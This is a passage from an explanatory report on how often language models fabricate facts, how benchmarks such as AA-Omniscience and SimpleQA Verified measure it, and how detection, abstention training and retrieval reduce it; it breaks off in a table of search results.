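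Models also share errors on real questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

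Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The best models may be becoming more alike, or their errors may overlap because they get few easy questions wrong and mostly miss those with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 paper, describes tempting wrong answers to the questions that all its tested models missed. These answers fitted a prominent association, but a condition in the question ruled them out.

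Taking a majority vote among models corrects fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

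Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Llama may have answered many of the questions Qwen missed correctly. Tan and colleagues' questions were also open-ended, so two wrong answers could differ in many more ways than on a multiple-choice test.

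### Software packages that several models invent

Software packages are a useful test of open-ended answers because public registries list the ones that exist. In the programming language Rust, packages are called crates. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, collected 48,494 crate references from code written by six models and classed 22% of them as hallucinations.

About 45% of these hallucinations were names of real modules, which are parts of a package, that the models had apparently treated as separate crates. An example is "thread", a module of Rust's standard library. Of the distinct module names misused this way, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other hallucinated names. Models were therefore more likely to share an error when it misplaced something real than when it was an outright invention.

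The counts may include correct code. A program can use "thread" by its short name if an earlier line imports it from the standard library. Five of the ten most frequent "crates" also look like ordinary Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as "thashset" for HashSet, possibly because the software misread a tab character. Similar mistakes affected earlier versions of Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of Python and JavaScript packages. After new checks against the live registries, Churilov removed 26 names that came only from correct import statements.

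The corrected study covers almost 200,000 responses from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of each model's package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. Of the 2,282 distinct invented names, 104 (under 5%) appeared in the responses of all five models. If the models produced these names independently, all five would hardly ever produce the same one.

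Churilov suggests two reasons. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, which every model then learns, or the models may apply a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Over half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character.

Attackers can exploit such names by registering malicious packages under them. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malware. A programmer who then looked up one of these names would find a package, but the package's existence would not make the model's suggestion correct or safe.

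### When agreement is still useful evidence

Agreement is strongest as evidence when wrong guesses are unlikely to match. Two models guessing an unknown person's birthday have hundreds of dates to choose from, so they will seldom agree. If they do agree, both probably learned the date from text, which may itself be wrong. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which showed that it was guessing. If two models both name Rome as the birthplace of an obscure Italian composer, their agreement is much weaker evidence, because Rome is an obvious guess.

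References can also take many forms, which may be why those that models repeated across runs in Naser's study were much more likely to match a real publication.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured the benefit of asking different models. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu selected one using the answers that four models gave independently. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the selected solution was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for Qwen's most common answer. On GPQA, the figures were 35.9% and 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

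Liu also derived a formula for the share of questions on which all the models give the same wrong answer, an error that no comparison of their answers can detect. In its simplest form,

undetectable share = P(all M models are wrong) × sᴹ

where s is the probability that a model that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer. If four models are all wrong on 10% of questions and s is 0.5, the undetectable share is 0.10 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%. If s is 0.9, it is 6.6%.

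The measured share was zero on two small sets of competition mathematics problems, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. Liu attributes the 14.3% to MMLU-Pro's ten fixed options, which make wrong answers coincide. But GPQA has only four options, which should make wrong answers coincide more often, so shared misconceptions probably contribute too.

Agreement can also reduce the number of samples needed without showing that the answer is true. Ding simulated a rule that stopped sampling once the answers agreed. The rule used 60% fewer samples than always taking 50, and its majority answer was wrong just as often.

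## How is fabrication measured, and how do current models score?

Suppose a model receives 100 factual questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate could be 20%, 25% or 50%, depending on the denominator:

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Questions it answered | 20 / 80 | 25% |
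| Questions it did not get right | 20 / 40 | 50% |

The 25% matters most to someone reading the answers, because it is the chance that any given answer is false. Audits of GPTKB and counts of invented references also divide by the number of answers given, since they cover only what a model produced. The 50% means that when the model does not give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time and abstains the other half.

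The choice of questions can matter even more. Designers often remove questions that nearly every model gets right, because these don't help rank models. So a fabrication rate of 20% on such a benchmark doesn't mean that 20% of everyday answers are false. If every question has an answer, the benchmark also can't test what a model does when asked about something that doesn't exist.

Benchmarks with open-ended questions often use a language model as the grader, because exact matching would reject correct answers worded differently from the answer key. The grader needs a rule for responses such as "probably 1937, but I'm not certain", which could count as an attempt or as an abstention. The benchmark also needs a rule for scoring abstentions, since scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing.

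### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. It subtracts points for wrong answers. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in six areas: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

Models answer in their own words and without tools, so the test is closed-book. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The benchmark then reports three figures:

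accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The model in the example above would have an accuracy of 60%, a hallucination rate of 50% and a net score of 40. The net score ranges from −100 to 100. It is zero for a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or for a program that responds "I don't know" to everything. A guess raises the net score on average if it is more than 50% likely to be right, so the scoring rule is the same as Kalai and colleagues' penalty with a confidence threshold of 0.5.

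### Scores in November 2026

In the November 2026 standings on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a lower net score of 46.

Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and 22% (68 − 46) incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it did not answer correctly, which is 22/32, or about 69%.

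For Gemini 4 Carbon, call the accuracy a. The share of wrong answers is then 0.11 × (1 − a), which gives

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54

a = 0.65 / 1.11 ≈ 0.586

So its accuracy is about 59%, and about 4.6% of its responses are wrong. In the table, a dagger (†) marks the derived figures.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59%† | 68% |
| Wrong | 4.6%† | 22%† |
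| Partial or not attempted | 37%† | 10%† |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69%† |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7%† | 24%† |

The published figures are rounded to whole numbers, so Fable 5.1's hallucination rate could be from about 65% to 73%. Each model also answered each question only once. If the 3,000 questions were a random sample, Fable 5.1's net score would have a margin of error of about three points. Its two-point gap behind Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48, may therefore be due to chance, but its eight-point gap behind Gemini 4 Carbon probably is not.

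Some of Fable 5.1's answers came from other models, because Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it with a default setting that sends requests flagged as unsafe to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Those two models produced about 4% of the output across all the company's tests in September. The ranking may also have changed since November, because Google released Gemini 4 Neon that month.

### Why the more accurate model may be the worse stand-in

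For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. If someone used each model to fill in a column of 100 values as hard to recall as the benchmark's questions, Gemini 4 Carbon would leave about 37 cells empty or incomplete, which the user could look up elsewhere, and about 5 of the values it filled in would be wrong. Fable 5.1 would leave about 10 gaps, but 22 of its values would be wrong, and the user couldn't tell from the table which ones.

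The better choice depends on what a wrong answer costs. If a right answer is worth one point and a wrong one costs k points, the two models score the same when

68 − 22k = 58.6 − 4.6k

which gives a k of about 0.54. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does about half as much harm as a right answer does good, or less. That could be true for someone who checks every value anyway and just wants as many correct starting points as possible. Someone who only wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right should set k at 9. Fable 5.1 would then score −130 per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon about 17.

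How much a model knows and how readily it abstains are partly separate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rises strongly with size among models whose parameters are public, but larger models did not always have better net scores. In the first results, Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because it had a lower hallucination rate.

A new version of a model can gain accuracy by answering more questions, but it can also give more wrong answers as a result. On version 1 of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, while Fable 5.1 had 67.2% and 72.6%. The share of all questions answered wrongly therefore rose from 22.0% to 23.8% (derived). Right and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 per 100 questions, so the net score did not change. By contrast, Claude Opus 5's net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, although its hallucination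 rate also rose by 14 points, to 50%, according to The Decoder's news report *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

The hallucination rate can mislead on its own. On version 1, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined almost every question it could not answer. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score is not among the top three. Its accuracy is therefore at most about 48% (derived), well below Gemini 4 Carbon's.

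A model that answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other 5 wrongly has a hallucination rate of 100%, although only 5% of its answers are false, because the rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. As models learn more, those questions become fewer and probably harder, so the rate can rise even while the total number of false answers falls.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% in its overall ranking of models and the hallucination rate 5%, so developers may pay more attention to accuracy.

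### Progress since the launch

When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8 and a hallucination rate of 48%, which implies that it answered about 36% of the questions correctly and 31% wrongly. The most accurate models, such as Grok 4 and GPT-5, ranked lower because they guessed more.

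Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of the 40 models tested had a positive score. The other 36 scored no higher than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have.

Net scores rose quickly over the next year. In the spring of 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, which means about 37% of its responses were wrong. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

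All these scores are from version 1, so most of the rise probably reflects better models. However, Artificial Analysis published 600 of the 6,000 questions at launch to help developers, and later models may have trained on them.

Scores from version 1.1 are not directly comparable with these. In October 2026 the company removed the 600 public questions and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models scored lower on the new set even though they had not changed, but Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. The difference between 4.8 at the launch and 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon therefore reflects changes in both the models and the questions.

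The company has published part of the new set too. When version 1.1 launched, the average net score of 86 models on the public questions was within 0.2 points of their average on the private ones. If later models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, they were probably trained on the public ones.

An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. At the launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. For someone who needs records from one field, the scores for that field are more useful than the overall score.

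### A test that penalizes guessing less

Google's *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 short factual questions, each with a single answer. The researchers selected them from SimpleQA, an older set by OpenAI, after removing duplicates and correcting errors in the answer key. The main score, F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. It simplifies to

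F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + questions attempted)

A model with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions would have an F1 of 120/180, or 0.67. If it guessed on the 20 questions it had skipped and got 8 right, its F1 would rise to 136/200, or 0.68, although it had made 12 more false statements. Its AA-Omniscience net score would fall from 40 to 36.

In general, a guess improves F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. When the benchmark appeared, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 55.6 out of 100, so a guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right would have raised its score. That model is now out of date, but its successors have the same incentive to guess. A high F1 therefore shows that a model can recall many facts, but is weaker evidence that it abstains when it should.

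### Separating missing knowledge from other failures

None of these scores explains why an answer was wrong. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to separate four causes by giving models different questions for each:

- Missing knowledge: the parameters lack the information.
- Wrong knowledge: the parameters hold false or outdated information.
- Reasoning errors: the model has the facts it needs but combines them wrongly.
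- Instruction errors: the model breaks a rule in the prompt, such as a limit on length.

The benchmark has 9,448 items, and the researchers tested 24 models on it. The table gives the error rates, in percent, for four of the models. The average weights the four causes equally.

| Model | Missing knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Reasoning | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
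| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6 | 17.8 | 24.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.2 | 19.8 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 17.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average of all 24 models, though newer models have since replaced it. Missing knowledge caused the fewest errors for most models, and the number of these errors did little to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, made about half as many of them as Gemini 3 Pro.

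Wu and colleagues call these figures hallucination rates, but they are 100 minus the score. For open questions, another model grades each response from 0 to 5, so a response that gets 4 counts as 20% hallucinated even if it contains no false statement. The figures therefore can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience.

PRISM also assigns a cause to each question in advance instead of checking what a particular model has stored. Of the 2,078 items on missing knowledge, 857 come from specialist subjects such as science and medicine, and many models may know the answers. Another 536 concern private information, and 275 recent events or research. Only 410, about a fifth, concern fictional things such as invented awards and universities. These items come closest to requests for records that do not exist. A model could invent many such records and still have a low error rate for missing knowledge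 overall. Giordano and Razniewski's test with 100 invented names measures this kind of fabrication more directly.

The separate scores are more useful for showing how a change affects a model. Wu and colleagues further trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its error rate in mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but its error rate rose from 12.0% to 29.6% for missing knowledge and from 43.2% to 67.0% for wrong knowledge. A benchmark that tested only mathematics would have shown an improvement, although the model became much less reliable as a source of facts.

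## Can false answers be caught or withheld without consulting a source?

Checking every answer against a source is slow, and a user may not have one. Researchers have therefore tried to catch false answers using models alone, by comparing repeated answers, reading a model's internal state, training it to abstain, or testing its answers against logical rules. These methods catch many wrong guesses but are much worse at catching falsehoods the model has learned as fact. They also usually reject some true answers.

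### Comparing the meanings of repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question. Counting exact matches exaggerates this variation, because "Florence" and "He was born in Florence" count as two answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, and software put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then calculated how widely the answers were spread over the groups. In its simplest form, which needs only the text of the answers,

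semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of the answers in each of the m groups.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born, and it answers Florence six times, Rome three times and Naples once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here is 0.39. If the model answers Rome all ten times, the entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong, since Conti was born in Florence.

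Researchers usually rate such detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79, while asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70.

Some of the false alarms come from grouping answers by meaning. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB launched its digital television service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The software treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer. Someone filling in a table can avoid this by asking for a fixed format, such as the year alone.

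Later tests have been less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on four newer open models. On question answering, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66, depending on the model. Two signals that take less computation scored 0.67 to 0.77: how improbable the tokens of a single answer were, and the model's response when asked whether its answer was true. But the study used only five samples per question, and its average includes multiple-choice questions and questions that come with a text, so the low scores may not apply to closed-book questions.

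The more serious weakness is that semantic entropy fails to detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues tested it separately on these self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples. Over eight combinations of model and question set, its AUROC averaged 0.88 for varying errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones, slightly worse than chance. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero and no right answer can score lower than that.

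In the earlier hypothetical set of 100 answers, 65 of the 70 true ones and 12 of the 30 false ones were stable. If these answers were records in a list, withholding every record whose samples disagree would remove 18 false records and 5 true ones. The other 12 false records would remain, and a stricter cutoff would not help because it would also remove the 65 stable true records.

### Checking a table value by value

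Two versions of a whole table can differ in many ways, so the check has to work on single facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim.

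The same procedure could correct some tables as well as flag errors. For example, the table that gave Maricopa County's area as 8,500 square miles should have given 9,224. If three separate answers gave the correct figure, the wrong value would make up one quarter of the answers and the right value three quarters. The entropy would be 0.56, and the check would flag the wrong value and supply the right one.

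This method requires a lot of computation, however. A table with 100 rows and five columns has 500 values, so sampling each one ten times would require 5,000 answers. Grouping the ten answers for each value can take up to 45 more comparisons.

Chakrabarti used a version that needs no extra questions. It compares each claim in a long answer with 25 fresh answers to the original prompt, sorts these by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and calculates the entropy over the three groups. This would work badly for lists. If an invented record appears in only one of the 25 new lists, the entropy is only 0.17, as low as if 24 of them had included it. Counting how many lists contain the record is safer.

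### Reading the model's internal state

Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that learns from these vectors to distinguish true statements from false ones. Training it requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Once trained, it can classify a statement after a single pass through the model, without repeated sampling.

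In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a probe called SAPLMA scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, well above semantic entropy. But they had trained it on part of each question set they tested it on. Someone with a new kind of list would have no marked examples to train on, so the probe's performance on unfamiliar material matters more.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested this with 18 methods, three small open models and nine sets of single claims. Their own method, INTRA, works in three steps:

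- At each of the model's middle layers, it combines the hidden states of all the tokens in a claim into one vector, giving more weight to the tokens that proved most informative in training.
- A simple classifier for each layer estimates the probability that the claim is true.
- A final formula combines the layers' estimates into one score.

All the training claims came from PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column shows the result when the same model judged each claim after reading five search results.

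| Claims | INTRA | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Facts about companies | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PopQA (not used in training) | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Simple facts and altered versions of them | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| General statements written by GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Long answers about little-known subjects | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Real-world claims that people had fact-checked | 0.67 | 0.74 |
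| Long answers about well-known subjects | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Claims in 25 languages | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The equal averages depend on the choice of model and claims. Without PopQA, where INTRA had the advantage of training on similar claims, search leads by 0.78 to 0.76. Across all three models, search averages 0.78 and INTRA 0.73. INTRA is much faster, taking about 0.06 seconds per claim compared with 0.95 for search.

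INTRA did best on short statements with a fixed form, which resemble the cells of a table. Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that researchers have used some of these datasets so often that high scores on them may be misleading. A user could run INTRA on records from a closed model such as Claude or GPT, because it requires only the text of a claim and the hidden states of an open model processing it. But asking GPT-4.1 whether each claim was true scored 0.84, higher than INTRA's average on any of the three models, so someone with access to a stronger model may do better by asking it directly.

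An AUROC does not directly show how many true records a filter would cost. For a rough conversion, assume that the scores of true and false records form two bell curves of equal width. Take the same list of 70 true and 30 false records, with a cutoff strict enough to catch 24 of the false ones. The filter would also remove this many true records:

| AUROC | Example from the study | True records lost, out of 70 |
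|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | INTRA, claims in 25 languages | 51 |
| 0.67 | INTRA, real-world claims | 41 |
| 0.78 | INTRA, average | 28 |
| 0.84 | GPT-4.1's verdict, average | 20 |
| 0.93 | INTRA, facts about companies | 7 |

Six false records would still pass in every case. With an AUROC of 0.93, the filter leaves 69 records, of which 63 are true. With 0.78, it leaves 48, of which 42 are true, and the user would have to look up the records it removed again.

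### Adding a second model

Probes also have difficulty with self-consistent errors, probably because a model's hidden states look much the same whether it repeats a learned falsehood or a learned fact. Tan and colleagues tried to get round this by adding a second model, which may not have learned the same falsehood. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe scores its hidden states. The final score is

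score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the researchers chose by testing different values on held-out examples.

The table shows each detector's AUROC, averaged over the same eight combinations of model and question set as before.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on a different question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
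| The same, with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

By the rough conversion above, raising the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.83 would reduce the number of true records wrongly flagged from 32 to 21 when catching 80% of the self-consistent errors. This improvement is the best evidence so far that a method that consults no source can catch errors that a model always repeats.

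Some of the gain may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of λ was 1, so the final score did not use the first model's probe at all. But second models with only 3 billion parameters also raised the AUROC, from 0.83 to between 0.84 and 0.85. The method is unlikely to help when both models have learned the same misconception.

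### Training a model to abstain

Detectors filter a model's answers without changing the model. A developer can instead train the model to abstain by giving wrong answers a lower reward than abstentions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

Llama 3.1 8B answered four question sets closed-book. Wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Abstentions rose from about 15% to 48%. When abstentions instead received the same −1 as wrong answers, the model stopped abstaining and answered 63.3% of the questions wrongly.

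In a column of 100 values as hard to recall as the answers to these questions, the trained model would fill in about 31 correctly and 21 wrongly, and leave 48 empty. This is a large improvement and loses very few true values, but 40% of the values filled in would still be false. That share would be lower on easier questions, since these were hard for a model of this size.

The training can also make a model abstain too often. It compares several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so the abstentions are above average and become more likely. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that such groups dominate early training, before the model's answers have improved. In one run, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and then stopped learning, because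 all its responses earned the same reward.

KARL changes the reward for abstaining according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. An abstention earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one response in the group is right, and +1 if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions also use a simpler reward that counts only right answers, so that the model improves its recall before it learns to abstain. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

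| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 41% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 56% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 75% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 72% |

The model trained with KARL gave more right answers than the one trained with TruthRL's reward, but also more wrong ones. One likely reason is that KARL penalizes abstaining even when only one of the sampled responses was right, which encourages guessing. Someone who cannot check the answers might prefer the model trained with TruthRL's reward.

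The outcome also depends heavily on how developers apply a reward. In Wei and colleagues' test, the TruthRL model gave wrong answers to 30.9% of the questions in Natural Questions, compared with 11.5% in Gao and colleagues' version. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

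### Is it better to train or to filter?

A model that abstains more will usually make fewer errors, even if it abstains at random. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with TruthRL's reward and therefore compared them with the untrained versions at equal answer rates. They ranked the untrained versions' answers by semantic entropy and withheld as many as the trained models had.

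The two approaches were almost equally good at choosing what to withhold. On average over nine combinations of model and question set, the untrained model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions on which the TruthRL model abstained, and on 84.6% of those withheld using semantic entropy. With either approach, about 15 of every 100 withheld answers had been right. The trained models made fewer errors among the answers they gave, but only because training had also improved their answers.

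This explains how TruthRL could withhold so many answers and lose so few correct ones overall. It lost some correct answers by abstaining but gained others by answering more accurately.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly, and used a probe to withhold the least reliable answers. At equal answer rates, the share of wrong answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but a filter is also easier to adjust. A user can choose a strict cutoff for medical records and a loose one for a first list of search terms. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that with a fixed penalty, changing the balance between wrong and withheld answers generally means retraining the model.

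Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge the original model's answers to TriviaQA questions. They compared it with a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence in its own answer. The trained filter let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the simpler one, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. For every 1,000 questions, the trained filter let through about 264 right answers and the simpler one about 156, while each let through about 45 wrong ones. However, a filter may work poorly on questions unlike those used to build it.

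On a version of Natural Questions scored with a penalty for errors, the same filter did worse than withholding every answer. So a user with an unusual kind of list should check a sample by hand before relying on any cutoff.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Instead of leaving a cell empty, a model could fill it in and state how likely the value is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

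reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With a confidence of 0.1, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p, and that highest average is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence in it. It earns no reward for giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero.

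Damani and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On questions like those used in training, which came with passages to read, the gap was 0.37 after ordinary training for correct answers and 0.03 after RLCR. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 63.0% and 62.1% respectively. On six other question sets without passages, the gap was 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR.

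RLCR therefore gives the user a confidence score for sorting out false records but does not remove them. On the six other sets, this score had an AUROC of 0.68. By the earlier conversion, a cutoff that caught 24 of the 30 false records would also remove about 40 of the 70 true ones. The trained model remained overconfident on unfamiliar questions. When it gave several incompatible answers to the same question, its stated confidences could add up to more than 1.

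*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that a model's stated confidence can vary even between samples that give the same answer. It proposes dropping stated confidence and rewarding the model when its right answers agree and its wrong answers differ. If this works for factual questions, false records will be easier to catch by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

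### Removing contradictions with logical rules

Software can also look for answers that cannot all be true. Two early systems, BeliefBank (2021) and ConCoRD (2022), weighted each of a model's answers by the model's confidence in it. A program called a solver then searched for the combination of answers that broke the fewest rules and overturned answers with the least total weight. BeliefBank took its rules from a prepared list, while ConCoRD used another language model to judge which answers conflicted.

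Suppose a model answers that Everett is in Massachusetts (weight 0.9), that Massachusetts is in the United States (0.99) and that Everett is in Canada (0.4). If a rule requires a city to be in the same country as its state, the solver has to drop at least one answer. It drops the one about Canada because that answer has the lowest weight.

In a list of records, this would catch a death date earlier than the birth date, or two different founding years for the same town. It would discard few true values as long as the model was more confident in them than in the false ones they contradicted. But if the model gave Rome more weight than Florence as Conti's birthplace, the solver would keep Rome and discard the right answer.

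Consistency rules, like a database's constraints, would accept false records that do not contradict each other. Rules can also add missing records, for example by listing a marriage under both partners. GPT-3 named Sara Lavington as Alan Turing's wife, so that rule would add a second false record listing Turing as her husband.

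## What changes when the facts are kept outside the model?

A filter can withhold a false value, but someone still has to find the true one. The alternative is to keep the facts in a store outside the model, such as a database, a collection of documents or the web. The model then interprets the question and writes the answer, and the store supplies the values. If someone asks how big Maricopa County is, the model works out that "big" probably means area, and the store returns the number.

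Some knowledge always stays inside the model, because the model needs to know something of the world to interpret a question. Its parameters may also hold a different answer from the one in the external store.

### Retrieval before answering

In the most common design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model or other software turns the question into a search query, and a search engine returns pages. Software adds the most relevant passages to the prompt, and the model generates its answer as usual. If a passage gives the county's area as 9,224 square miles, the model becomes much more likely to generate that number. But its parameters still affect the probabilities, so it can generate a different one.

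In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) tested four models with their built-in web search, and later updated the results with runs from August 2026. The test included 783 questions about facts dated before May 2024, which the models could have learned in training. Another 288 questions were about facts that had changed since then, such as who now leads a company. The models could search up to twice per question or not at all. Kale also built a simple pipeline that always searched Google and put a summary of the top two results in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

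| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Changed facts, built-in search | Changed facts, Google pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3 | 84.6 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
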